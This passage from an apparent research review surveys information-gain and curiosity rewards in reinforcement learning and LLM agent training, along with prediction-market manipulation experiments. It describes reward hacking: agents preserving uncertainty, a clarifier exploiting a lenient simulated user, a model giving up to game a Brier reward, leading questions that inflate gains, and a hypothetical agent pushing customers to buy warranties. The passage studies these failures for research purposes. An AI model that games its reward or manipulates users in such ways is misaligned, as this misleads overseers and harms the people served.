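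The gadget's effect on a wall was not irreducibly random. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) point out in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent could in theory predict it, but that doing so seems to require more knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. An agent can therefore keep surprising itself in a predictable world, as long as it can trigger events too complicated for its model.

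The gadget was only part of the problem. Savinov and colleagues also measured how much area each agent covered in mazes with no goal. The agent with Pathak's reward scored 72, while an agent with no reward, which in effect moved at random, scored 191. Removing the gadget raised the scores to 87 and 217, so the curious agent still covered less than half as much ground as the random one. Based on videos, Savinov and colleagues hypothesise that the curious agent stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view the most, so it could find surprises without having to create them.

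Their remedy is to reward the agent for reaching places that are far from anything it remembers. During an episode, the agent stores summaries of up to 200 observations. A network trained on its past movements estimates whether it could get from one observation to another within about five actions. The bonus for a new observation is

α(β − C),

where α sets the size of the bonus, β is 0.5, and C is a number from 0 to 1 that is high if the agent could easily have reached the new observation from those in memory. Firing at a wall changes the picture, but the new picture is only one action away from the old one. C is therefore close to 1, and the bonus is negative.

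This agent scored 24.7 points in mazes where the goal was never in the starting room, compared with 11.2 for an agent with Pathak's reward and 8.6 for one with no curiosity reward. A version that kept retraining its network as it learned scored 40.5. Each figure is an average over 30 training runs.

Savinov and colleagues also tested the agents with a television that covered a quarter of their view. In one version the television showed new static at every step, and in another the static changed only when the agent used a special action. The table gives average scores in a somewhat easier set of mazes.

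| Reward for curiosity | No television | Static changes at every step | Static changes when the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| Prediction error | 23.8 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Distance from memory | 26.2 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| Distance from memory, with retraining | 41.6 | 28.2 | 18.9 |

The first row is a reason to interpret television experiments cautiously. An agent with no curiosity reward has no incentive to watch static, yet controllable static cut its score by 64%, almost as much as the 68% fall for the agent rewarded for prediction error. The television must therefore also lower scores in some way other than by attracting curiosity, perhaps by cluttering the image that the agent uses to navigate. The same pattern appeared when the special action switched between pictures of animals. Increasing the number of pictures from 3 to 30 cut the error-based agent's score from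 10.0 to 6.9 and that of the agent without curiosity from 11.5 to 8.5.

The memory-based reward avoids the incentive because it rewards distance rather than information, and the agent can't create distance by pressing a button, as it can with surprises. But useful discoveries close at hand, such as the contents of a box the agent has just opened, would also earn little. And because the agent's memory is wiped after every episode, it earns the same bonus again for exploring the same places. This suits a maze that changes each time, but it would be a poor way to reward lasting knowledge.

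### Watching without stopping

*Information is Power* provides the clearest evidence that rewarding an agent for gaining information can lead it to preserve uncertainty. In its experiments, agents could either watch a moving object or stop it.

The simplest environment is a small grid with an empty room and a busy room, where two particles drift. The agent sees only the squares next to it. It can "tag" a particle within view, which stops it permanently. Tagging both particles is the best way for the agent to keep track of them, since it then knows their positions even when it can't see them. A larger version of the grid has five particles. In a third environment, a box bounces around a large room, and the agent can freeze it or pen it against a wall. The fourth is a shooting game in which the agent stands still, turns and fires at approaching monsters.

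None of the agents received a task reward. One was rewarded for information gain, measured as the relative entropy from the belief its model predicted just before each observation to its belief just after. This measurement causes trouble for exploring robots because it ignores uncertainty that arises between observations. The agent can be rewarded again each time it observes a drifting particle, but it gets almost no reward for observing a tagged one.

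The table compares this agent with one that acted at random and three that received other rewards. "Low surprise" rewards observations that resemble earlier ones. "Stability" rewards beliefs that stay close to the agent's average belief over the episode. "Mixed" adds information gain to a reward for beliefs that are unsurprising given the episode so far.

| Result | Information gain | Random | Low surprise | Stability | Mixed |
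|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles stopped, small grid | 0% | 61% | 25% | 95% | 92% |
| Particles in view, small grid | 55% | 28% | 27% | 66% | 94% |
| Particles stopped, large grid | 26% | 27% | 11% | 58% | 67% |
| Particles in view, large grid | 23% | 14% | 9% | 46% | 50% |
| Time with box captured | 57% | 54% | 46% | 73% | 84% |
| Time with box in view | 54% | 16% | 20% | 67% | 88% |
| Monsters killed | 0.2 | 14.2 | 7.6 | 28.2 | 0 |
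| Monsters in view | 1.15 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.16 |

Each figure is an average over 150 test episodes, 50 for each of three random seeds. Three seeds is few, but some of the differences are very large.

In both the small grid and the shooting game, the agent rewarded for reducing uncertainty left the world less predictable than random behaviour did. In the grid, the agent rewarded for information gain kept the particles in view about twice as much as the random agent did but never stopped one, while the random agent stopped 61% of them by accident. As a result, the particles' positions had an entropy of 1.95 over the episode, compared with 1.19 under random play. In the shooting game, the agent turned until a monster was close, then swung its view back and forth around it and killed almost nothing.

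The effect was weaker in the large grid, where the agent stopped about as many particles as the random agent and captured the box slightly more often. In the small grid, the agent may simply have ignored the tagging action because tagging didn't increase its reward, rather than because tagging reduced it. Another agent, rewarded for having control over what it would see next, didn't stop any particles in the small grid either.

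Rewards recorded in selected episodes with the box support the stronger explanation. The information-gain reward rose while the box was in view and free to move, and it stayed low throughout an episode in which the agent froze it. An agent that froze the box would have given up reward, like the technician who repairs the erratic gauge.

With the mixed reward, the agent tended to trap the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box bounced between the wall and the agent at every step. *Information is Power* hypothesizes that the agent left the box some movement because this gave it more information gain. The agent rewarded for stability froze the box more often. The mixed-reward agent kept the box captured for more of the time, but the entropy of the box's position was higher, at −0.06 compared with −0.96. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative.) Some of that gap arose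 because training with the mixed reward was less reliable and some runs went badly.

With the same mixed reward, the agent stopped 92% of the particles in the small grid, so adding information gain doesn't always make an agent leave things moving. In the shooting game, however, the mixed-reward agent watched monsters and killed none, perhaps because the information-gain part of the reward outweighed the other part.

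### Hiding in empty rooms

Rewarding an agent for low surprise can produce the opposite failure, where the agent avoids seeing uncertainty instead of reducing it. In the small grid, the low-surprise agent often stayed in the empty room, where its observations were predictable because it couldn't see the particles moving outside. It stopped fewer particles than the random agent in both grids.

Rewarding the agent for low entropy in its beliefs, rather than in its observations, should in principle fix this, because the agent becomes less certain where a particle is once it moves out of sight. In practice, an agent rewarded this way in the small grid stopped only 6% of the particles and had 1% of them in view on average. A reward based on beliefs works only if the agent's model includes the particles and treats them as still moving when the agent isn't looking. If the model leaves them out,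 the agent can be very certain of its beliefs even though it has missed most of the world. *Information is Power* tries to reduce this risk by training a separate exploring agent to collect data where the model is weak.

The stability reward worked much better. To keep its beliefs close to their average over the episode, an agent has to find the moving objects and then stop them. The agent killed 28.2 monsters per episode, about the same as the 28.0 killed by a network trained on the game's actual score. But the paper warns that this reward could be dangerous outside a simulation. Several robots with the same reward might learn to trap or disable one another, and a robot among living things might trap or destroy them, because a trapped animal is easier to predict.

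### Subtracting predicted randomness

Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep the reward for error but subtract the part that the agent expected. Their network makes two predictions about the next observation, its average value and its variance. The reward is

squared error − η × predicted variance,

where η is a weight that the designer chooses. If static has a variance of 4, the average squared error is also 4, so with η = 1 the reward averages zero once the network has learned the variance. In a new room, the network makes large errors that it didn't expect, so the reward is high.

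The experiments tested the method with noise that the agent could trigger. In a grid of four or six rooms, one action did nothing but fill about half of the agent's next observation with random values. This greatly reduced the number of states that an ordinary error-based agent visited but barely affected the agent with the new reward. In versions of Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, an extra action replaced the next frame with randomly chosen photographs. The new agent again did far better than the ordinary one. Each result comes from five training runs.

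The photographs also trapped agents using two other rewards that researchers had considered fairly safe. *Random network distillation* rewards an agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network. These errors should shrink as images become familiar. *Ensemble disagreement* trains several models and rewards the agent when their predictions differ. In theory, the models should all learn to make the same average prediction for pure noise, so the reward should disappear. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that both methods fail if the source can produce a very large number of new images. Ensemble disagreement had worked despite the noise in the grid, so a method that works with one noisy television may still fail with another.

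Their most interesting example involved no added noise. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives between banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves one maze and enters another. An agent with Pathak's reward learned to keep driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode. It used the exits much as the coin-tosser uses a coin.

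Subtracting the predicted variance from Pathak's reward kept the agent out of this trap. A version that predicted the raw image learned that the police wouldn't chase it unless it robbed a bank, which left it free to explore. Over five runs, it explored well in two, explored extremely well in two, and stopped exploring in one.

The method depends on careful tuning. Training penalizes the network for predicting a high variance, since high predictions could otherwise offset all its errors. With a weight of 0.1 on this penalty, the agent in the grid visited 100 new states without the television and 92 with it. With a weight of 1, it visited 85 without the television and only 5 with it. In Super Mario Bros., the setting that took the agent furthest in the normal game reached a distance of 1,092, but only 451 with the television. Another setting reached 725 without it and 814 with it. A designer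 who tuned the agent in a quiet environment could easily choose a setting that fails in a noisy one.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of variance may be wrong, especially in unfamiliar places, where an exploring agent most needs them. The network may also be unable to distinguish random events from those that are too difficult for it to predict. It would then learn to predict large errors when the agent fired at a wall, and the agent would lose interest. That would help in a maze, but it could also discourage an agent from studying anything difficult.

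### Rewarding improvement

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, return to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding a fall in error. Their agent regularly updates a model that predicts its next observation. A second network estimates how large the error would have been before the latest update, and the reward is

expected log error before the update − log error now.

If the expected error was 0.5 and the error is now 0.25, the reward is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the error grows, the reward is negative. For static, chance gains and losses average out to zero. The second network matters because comparing the model with a single earlier version can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something.

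Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their reward is zero exactly when the agent has gained no information about how the world works, and is otherwise at least proportional to the information gained. The proof assumes that every observation contains normally distributed noise of the same size. A television that shows random photographs when the agent presses a button violates this assumption, so support for the method in such environments has to come from experiments.

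The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The next image after a 0 was always the same 0, while the next image after a 1 was a random digit from 2 to 9. With the new method, the rewards for the two kinds of image were similar from the start, and both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 steps, and its rewards for the two kinds of image differed before then, which would temporarily attract an agent to the random images. A recent memory-based method, which rewards distance from past observations, never stopped giving higher rewards for the random images.

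The second experiment used a three-room maze with 2,176 states and no task reward. Hou and colleagues ran it without noise, with a wall that displayed static, and with a random photograph that appeared whenever the agent did nothing. Over ten runs, their agent, which was rewarded for improvement, visited an average of 1,434 states with the static wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other agent. Its reported overall average implies that it visited about 1,269 states in the maze without noise, slightly fewer than the memory-based agent's 1,276. Rewarding improvement therefore had an advantage only in the noisy mazes, and even the best agent left about a third of the states unvisited.

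The rivals fell furthest behind when they could trigger the noise themselves. The memory-based agents in Savinov and colleagues' experiment had also done worse with controllable static than with constant static. The agents may have been exploiting the noise, but there are other possible explanations. An extra useless action also gives an agent another way to waste a step, and the photographs replaced the agent's entire view.

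The third experiment used three Atari games, each with and without noise that appeared when the agent did nothing. Hou and colleagues' agent had the best score in four of the six cases. Noise cut its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The agent that had done best in the normal version of Space Invaders lost its entire score with the noise.

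### Tests in 2026

Recent experiments still differ in who controls the noise. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares both of Schmidhuber's 1991 rewards, among others, in a 30 × 30 grid where half of the squares show random patterns. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) rewards an agent for reaching places where the future looks improbable given its past experience. Its agent visited every state of a 256 × 256 grid that contained a noisy region. In both cases, the agent finds the noise by walking into it, so the experiments test whether it gets distracted but not whether it creates uncertainty.

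*CIG* (2026) uses two sets of grid puzzles in which the floor within the agent's view takes on new random colours whenever the agent uses the action for dropping an object. The agent controls when the colours change but not which colours appear. Earlier tests often attached the noise to an otherwise useless action, which an agent could learn to avoid. In *CIG*, dropping things can be useful because the puzzles involve fetching keys and moving objects, so the agent has to use the action without becoming absorbed in the colour changes.

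Rewards based on improvement handle random colours easily because the colours contain nothing to learn. A television that showed a new, fairly simple cartoon after each button press would be much harder. The agent's predictions would improve as it watched, and once it had learned one cartoon it could press the button for another. Subtracting randomness wouldn't help, because each cartoon would be predictable after some study. Forgetting could have a similar effect, as it did for the agent with two switches, because the agent could earn the reward again by relearning an old room. Hou and colleagues' experiments don't include anything like the cartoons, so they show that an agent can learn to ignore noise, but not that it would stop making new things to learn.

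## Experiments with language models paid for information

Developers now train language models to work as agents that search the web, question users and operate software over many steps. Some reward these agents for each step that raises a model's confidence in the right answer. An agent could earn more of this reward by finding out more, but depending on the details of the reward formula, it might also do so by starting out less confident.

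### Why reward every step

The simplest reward depends only on the agent's final answer. In a common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the agent attempts each task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If the attempts all fail or all succeed, none is above average and the agent learns nothing from the task. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that early in the training of a model with 7 billion parameters, all the attempts got the same score in 31% of groups on a collaborative programming benchmark and in 76% on a benchmark of long customer-service tasks.

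A reward for the final answer can also penalize a good step because of a later mistake. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked who plays the hitman in *The Hitman's Bodyguard*. Its search found documents pointing to Samuel L. Jackson, but the agent answered wrongly. The answer received no reward, although the search had an information gain of 0.81 nats.

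*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) found that agents rewarded only for outcomes can improve their scores without learning to ask for more information. This was partly because the agents made poor use of the replies, so a good question often received no more reward than a bad one. When a stronger reasoner processed the same questions and replies, good questions were much more closely linked to success.

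### Rewards for searching

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, reward an agent at each step for the change in its probability of giving the correct answer:

p_t − p_{t−1}.

If a search raises this probability from 10% to 30%, the reward is 0.2. If the next search lowers it to 25%, the reward is −0.05. At the last step, the agent instead earns a score based on how closely its answer matches the correct one.

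This reward is signed, and its target is an answer that the dataset fixed in advance. The rewards telescope, so an agent can't gain by losing confidence and then regaining it. A small loophole remains because Wang and colleagues subtract the group's average step reward before using the rewards. If that average is −0.02, a step that changes nothing counts as +0.02, so an agent facing a hopeless question could benefit from dragging out the search. If the average is positive, such steps count against the agent.

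On seven question-answering datasets, a 7-billion-parameter model rewarded for both information gain and its final answer scored 58.7 on average, compared with 51.9 when it was rewarded only for its final answer. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 47.6 and 32.3. Rewarding only information gain produced scores of 52.8 for the larger model and 34.4 for the smaller one, slightly better than rewarding only the answer. Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding from this that their reward "is not subject to reward hacking". Training didn't collapse, but the agent had few ways to exploit the reward, since it couldn't change the correct answer or the pages it searched.

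Hu and colleagues use a different starting point. Their reward for a search is

log p(correct answer | question and documents found) − log p(correct answer | question alone).

To estimate each probability, they sample 12 answers from the model and group them by meaning, so that "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as the same. They count only the group that matches the correct answer, because rewarding the fall in entropy across all the groups would also reward a model for becoming certain of a wrong answer. The reward can be negative. In one example, the agent had to say whether *Instinct* and *Popular Mechanics* are both magazines. Its search found a song called "Instinct", and the reward was −0.915.

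Hu and colleagues prove that falls in entropy telescope, but the reward they train on doesn't. Their algorithm compares every search with the question alone, so finding the same document twice gives the same reward twice. The agent still gains nothing from the repetition, because its total depends on the average reward per search. But if the first search yields a reward of 1.4 nats and the second yields 0.7, the second lowers the average even though it may be needed to answer the question.

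The starting confidence comes from the model being trained, so the model might get more reward by becoming worse at answering unaided. GRPO largely prevents this because it compares attempts by the same model at the same question. A lower starting confidence raises the reward of every attempt that includes a search by the same amount, so the increase cancels out when those attempts are compared. The only remaining effect would be to favor searching over answering immediately.

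Hu and colleagues trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, allowing two searches per question during training. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 34.6% accuracy and the larger one 39.1%, compared with 30.1% and 36.9% for the best competing models of the same sizes. Without the information reward, the smaller model's accuracy was 29.9%. Its accuracy was highest when that reward had a weight of 0.6, but fell to 30.4% at 0.8 and rose to 32.0% at 1. This uneven pattern suggests that some of the gain came from chance differences between training runs.

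### Rewards for questioning a user

People often give agents incomplete instructions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a small model, the clarifier, to ask the user a question when a larger agent lacks information. The reward for a question is

[log P(goal | history, question, reply) − log P(goal | history)] / L,

where the goal is a written description of what the user wants and L is its length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Staying silent earns zero.

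In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and use a particular gift card. Asking whether the customer still wants the exchange reveals nothing new and earns −0.05. Asking for the payment method reveals the number of the gift card, which is part of the goal, and earns 0.65.

Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on simulated retail conversations, then tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. It raised the average success rate of an 8-billion-parameter agent from 15.4% to 17.8%. An untrained clarifier lowered the rate to 14.9%, even though it asked 4.2 questions per task and the trained one asked 1.3. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised the average from 23.6% to 27.3%. These gains are modest, since the first agent completed only about two more of the 115 retail tasks.

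This reward is also signed, and the benchmark fixes the user's goal before the conversation. The clarifier has little opportunity to lower its starting confidence, because training doesn't credit a question with gains from later questions. The formula also measures confidence before the question, so any confusion caused by the question's wording lowers the reward.

The clarifier supplies both probabilities, so if training could adjust them directly, it could increase the reward by lowering the first one. Deng and colleagues prevent this by treating the reward as a fixed number when they update the model. They also plotted the two probabilities separately. The first fluctuated mildly during training, while the gap between the two tended to widen. This is good evidence that the reward rose because the clarifier got better replies, not because it started out less confident.

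In another comparison, they rewarded only confidence after the reply, without subtracting the starting confidence, and the success rate fell to 12.8%. This drop is hard to interpret because the questions that training compares all follow the same history, so subtracting the same number from each shouldn't change which ones it reinforces. It may reflect how this version scored silence, or it may be chance.

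### When a question changes the goal

Deng and colleagues assume that the user's goal doesn't depend on the question. Under this assumption, and leaving out the division by length, Bayes' theorem turns the reward into

log [P(reply | goal, question, history) / P(reply | question, history)].

A reply therefore earns more if it is specific to the user's real goal. If the question can change the goal, the reward has an additional term:

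log [P(goal | question, history) / P(goal | history)].

This term rewards the agent for making the user's eventual goal more likely, which could encourage manipulation. Suppose 10% of customers want an extended warranty. If the agent asks a neutral question, it earns 3.32 bits from each customer who says yes and 0.15 bits from each who says no, or 0.47 bits on average. If the developer records the goal as whatever the customer finally bought, the agent can earn 3.32 bits every time by asking a pushy question that talks every customer into buying the warranty. The agent would earn most by steering customers towards things they were unlikely to want, as a trader earns most by forcing an event that the market considered unlikely.

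This can't happen in the benchmark, where the simulated user follows a goal written in advance. But a developer who trained an agent on real conversations would have to infer each user's goal, and the final purchase would be obvious evidence to use.

### Rewards that agents have gamed

In preliminary experiments, Deng and colleagues found that the clarifier exploited its reward. The benchmark's cooperative simulated user responded to vague questions by revealing the next part of its goal, so the clarifier soon learned to keep asking whether there was any additional information. This earned high rewards but didn't prepare it for situations that required a precise question. They therefore used a stricter simulated user for training, which answered vague questions with "No, that's all" or asked the agent to be more specific.

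The clarifier didn't create uncertainty here, since the user's goal was already hidden. It was rewarded for information it had done almost nothing to obtain. The remedy also relies on the strict user to judge which questions are vague, and a clarifier could presumably learn to add just enough detail to satisfy that user.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a failure in the opposite direction. Models answered questions and stated their confidence in each answer, and one reward was based on the Brier score. On one question, a model gave up in six of eight attempts, with answers such as "Unknown" and a confidence of zero. This is consistent with the Brier score, which rewards a model for *having* little uncertainty and so for making its own performance predictable. A model with a 40% chance of being right expects a penalty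 of 0.24 if it reports 40% confidence. If it deliberately gives a useless answer and reports zero confidence, it gets no penalty.

### Where the measurement starts, again

An agent can still gain reward from confusion if the formula measures its starting confidence too late. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) reward an agent's questions based on how much the user's reply raises a frozen model's log-probability of the correct answer. The frozen model is a separate copy that doesn't change during training. They calculate the starting point by deleting the reply but keeping the question, so it reflects the model's confidence after the question has been asked.

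Suppose a user asks for a company's tax figure without giving the year, and the frozen model assigns a probability of 50% to the correct figure, which is for 2019. The agent could ask which year the user means. If the reply raises the probability to 95%, the gain is 0.64 nats. If the agent instead asks, "You mean 2018, don't you?", the probability might fall to 10% before the user replies, "No, 2019." The final probability is again 95%, but the measured gain is 2.25 nats, so the agent earns a reward for an error that it introduced and the user corrected.

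Robots that measure their uncertainty only after moving have the same problem. Deng and colleagues avoid it by measuring confidence before the question. *CIGPO* (2026), which rewards agents for reading evidence, also uses a frozen model. It compares the model's confidence before and after each new piece of evidence, so the rewards add up to the overall change in confidence.

Li and colleagues limit each gain to between −0.5 and 2 nats, which caps the reward for a leading question. But these limits also make large losses count less than equally large gains. If one reply misleads the frozen model by 2 nats and the next corrects it, the agent loses 0.5 and then gains 2.

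They don't report any leading questions of this kind, and in their example the trained agent asks which period the user means. On a set of financial questions, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.795, compared with 0.744 without the information reward. When the agent's own changing model supplied the probabilities instead of the frozen one, the score fell to 0.607, and the agent asked for clarification on only 23% of ambiguous questions instead of 87%. Each result comes from a single training run. Freezing the model that supplies the probabilities seems to help, but it doesn't prevent the agent from misleading that model with its question.

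Kong and colleagues reward an agent when a reply changes what the agent does next, so the target is the agent's own behaviour rather than a fixed answer. They compare the probability of the agent's next action given the reply with its probability when the text "No information found" replaces the reply. They prove that the expected reward equals the information the reply carries about the agent's next action, so it can't be negative.

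An agent could in principle collect this reward indefinitely by using the coin-tosser's strategy with the user as the source of randomness. It could ask the user for a random letter, repeat it, and then ask for another. If it would otherwise have guessed evenly among 26 letters, each round would earn about ln 26 ≈ 3.26 nats, although the letter has nothing to do with the task.

Kong and colleagues limit the danger by combining the information reward with a reward for completing the task. The information reward counts for less when some attempts at a task do better than others, and for most when all the attempts get the same score and the task reward therefore provides no guidance. Their experiments suggest that this balancing matters. The full method averaged 0.455 across their benchmarks, compared with 0.400 when the weight on information was constant. The information reward alone averaged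 0.312, not much better than the untrained model's 0.267.

They also checked whether the agent was asking questions just to get long, irrelevant replies. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were targeted questions and 12.4% were generic. With a constant weight, generic questions became much more common and conversations grew longer. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' agent did about as well when rewarded only for information as when rewarded only for the final answer. The difference may be that their information reward was for raising confidence in the correct answer, and any search that does this is at least relevant to the task.

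| Reward | Does losing confidence cost the agent? | Is the target fixed before the agent acts? | Could the agent earn more by first lowering its confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, the correct answer | No, because the rewards telescope |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, the correct answer | No, because the starting point is the question alone |
| Deng and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in the simulation | No, because each question earns only its own reward |
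| Li and colleagues | Yes, up to 0.5 nats | Yes, the correct answer | Yes, by asking a misleading question |
| Kong and colleagues | Not on average | No, it is the agent's next action | It needn't, because it can make its actions depend on irrelevant replies |

### Models that write their own questions

Some developers go further and reward a model directly for finding questions that leave another model uncertain. In Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, this is the job of a model called the challenger. It writes training questions for a second model, the solver. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on this system, gives the challenger's reward as

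1 − 2|m − ½|,

where m is the probability of the solver's most likely answer. If the solver gives the same answer in five attempts out of ten, the reward is 1. If it does so in nine out of ten, the reward is 0.2, and if it always gives the same answer, the reward is zero. The purpose is to produce questions of medium difficulty, which are neither too easy nor too hard to learn from.

But a solver's answers can be split on a question that nobody can answer. If the challenger asks whether a coin landed heads, without giving any evidence, and the solver answers "yes" half the time, the challenger receives the maximum reward. A question with two equally natural readings can earn the same reward. If a question invites so many different guesses that the most common answer comes up only one time in ten, the reward is 0.2. The formula discourages some unanswerable questions, but not those with two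 plausible answers.

Discarding questions on which the solver is too consistent or too scattered wouldn't solve this, because its answers to the coin question fall between those extremes. If the solver then trained on its own majority answer, it might start answering "heads" every time. Its uncertainty would disappear without it learning anything, and the challenger would need another question like the coin toss. The two models would be creating and removing uncertainty much as the coin-tosser does.

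The challenger alone doesn't meet the first condition for manufactured uncertainty, because it is rewarded for the solver's uncertainty and not for removing it. The system in *Absolute Zero* (2025) comes closer, because a single model both proposes coding tasks and learns to solve them.

Real training runs evidently contain enough good questions to be useful. Huang and colleagues report that after three rounds, one 8-billion-parameter model had improved by 3.81 points on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and a 3-billion-parameter model by 3.65. These gains don't show how many of the questions had no answer. Someone would have to check a sample by hand, preferably from each round, to see whether the proportion rises as the challenger learns which questions are rewarded.

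Successors to the method address parts of the problem. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* argues that the solver's confusion poorly predicts whether a question would teach it to use tools. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. A judge could reject unanswerable questions, but if it trained alongside the other two models, it might learn the same mistakes. Coding tasks allow a more reliable check, because running a program shows what it does, as long as nothing in it is random.

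*Absolute Zero* aims for tasks from which the model can learn the most, which should exclude coin tosses but not necessarily trivia. A challenger could invent a code in which each letter stands for a number, wait for the solver to learn it, and then invent another. Every code would have a correct answer, and the solver would really learn it. Testing the solver on a separate set of useful problems would reveal the waste, because its scores there would stop improving.

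### Market making and debate

None of these experiments directly tests whether an agent learns to create uncertainty so that it can earn a reward for removing it, and the evidence on market making and debate has the same gap. Gho and colleagues assumed good faith on both sides when they tested market making between language models, so their results can't show whether an adversary rewarded for changing a prediction would learn to withhold evidence. A simple test would be to train the two models on the one-coin version of Hubinger's proposal and count how often the adversary reveals the coin, which in theory should be half the time.

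Barnes and Christiano found that a debater can leave a judge confused by using obfuscated arguments, but their debaters were trying to win, and nobody rewarded them for clearing up the confusion. Measuring the judge's accuracy at the end of a debate also wouldn't reveal an error that a debater planted and later corrected.

An experimenter would need to record the judge's probability for the right answer before the first message and after each message. Three groups of otherwise identical models could train on the same questions. The first group would receive a reward for each rise in that probability and no penalty for a fall, the second would receive the same reward but also a penalty for each fall, and the third would receive a reward only for the judge's final accuracy. If the probability fell further before recovering in the first group than in the others, the one-sided reward would be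 the likely cause. The models would need to know things the judge doesn't and have enough turns to plant an error and correct it.

This test would be easier to run with Li and colleagues' method, because the frozen model already provides the probabilities. The experimenter would train one agent with the starting point measured after the question, as Li and colleagues do, and another with it measured before. Recording the frozen model's confidence before the question, after the question and after the reply would show whether the first agent learned to ask misleading questions. In the tax example, a misleading question would produce readings of 50%, 10% and 95%, while simply asking for the year would leave the second reading near 50%.

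## Laboratory experiments with people

Economists have run experimental markets with volunteers for decades. They give each trader a private clue, pay for good trades and record every price. Because the experimenters know all the clues, they can easily spot a trade that contradicts the trader's own clue, which is rarely possible in a live market.

### Waiting and bluffing

Theory predicts that traders under a market scoring rule will trade honestly if their information overlaps, but may wait or bluff if it is complementary, as in the market on two coins. The University Record's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows* describes a mathematical model by Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami in which bluffing was profitable under a wide range of conditions. Sami then helped test whether real people bluff.

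Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, ran laboratory markets with different patterns of information. Traders either took turns in a fixed order or traded whenever they liked, as in most live markets. When the order was fixed, traders with complementary information delayed more than traders whose information overlapped, and prices took longer to reflect what they knew, but they didn't bluff more. When people could trade at any time, the theory's predictions failed.

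Delay without extra bluffing is close to what Gao and colleagues proved a year later for markets of the election type, where the trader with the last turn does best by waiting. Waiting is also much easier to think of than bluffing, and it doesn't require losing money first. The prediction probably failed in the free-for-all markets because nobody has a guaranteed last turn, so a trader who waits might find that someone else has already corrected the price.

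*Three Essays on the Economics of Information Systems*, Jian's doctoral dissertation, reports that traders in the experiments bluffed more when their information was complementary, which contradicts the published article. The journal version deserves more weight, but the disagreement suggests that any effect on bluffing was fragile. The effect could depend on how the experimenters classified trades, since a small move in the wrong direction might be a bluff or just a mistake.

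These markets are the best laboratory evidence from people on the problem of manufactured uncertainty. Some traders who were paid to remove error from the price delayed removing it. The damage seems to have been limited, since the fixed-order markets, where traders delayed strategically, still pooled information more accurately than the markets without a fixed order.

### Paying traders to mislead

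In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and Porter gave some traders a payment, separate from their trading profits, that depended on the median transaction price. These traders therefore wanted the price to be high whatever the asset was worth. This did not make prices less accurate. The other traders allowed for the bias by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade.

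Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found much more damage. They recruited 168 students at the University of Exeter for 14 sessions of 12 people. Eight people in each session were traders, and the other four were managers who would use the prices to make a decision. In each of the session's 14 main rounds, the computer chose one of three states, X, Y or Z, to be true, with equal probability. It ruled out one false state for four of the traders and the other false state for the other four. This left each trader with one bit of uncertainty, but together they knew the answer.

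The traders then had two minutes to buy and sell three securities, one for each state. The security for the true state paid 10 units of experimental money and the others paid nothing. The managers saw every transaction price and voted on a policy. Choosing the policy that matched the true state earned each manager 400 units, and choosing either of the others lost 400. Keeping the status quo earned 100. A manager should therefore vote for a policy only if its chance of being right is above 62.5%.

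Two of the eight traders, always in the same information group, were potential manipulators. In some rounds they had the same interests as everyone else. In others they earned 1,000 units if the managers chose the policy for the state that the two traders knew to be false, and lost 400 if the managers chose either other policy. In half of the sessions, everyone heard at the start of a round whether it included manipulators. In the rest, the other participants knew only that there was a 50% chance that it did.

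| Type of round | Highest price was on the true state | Managers' votes that followed the highest price | Rounds in which managers adopted the right policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 93% | 89% | 93% |
| No manipulators, but others weren't told | 95% | 76% | 76% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 59% | 59% |
| Manipulators, but others weren't told | 68% | 58% | 43% |

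Suppose, for example, that Y is true and the two manipulators know that X is false. They bid only for X. The four other traders know that Z is false, so the price of Z collapses and everyone can rule it out. But those four already knew about Z, and because X and Y are both in demand, neither they nor a manager who sees only the prices can tell which is true. In this analysis the manipulators can't push the price of X above that of Y, but they can preserve one bit of uncertainty that honest trading would have removed.

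The actual prices roughly fitted this account. The false security that the manipulators were promoting typically traded around 5 units, when it should have been worthless, and the true security fell below 10. The manipulators averaged 605 units a round when the others knew about them and 667 when they didn't. Choo and colleagues calculate that doing nothing would have earned them 250 if the managers had then chosen correctly.

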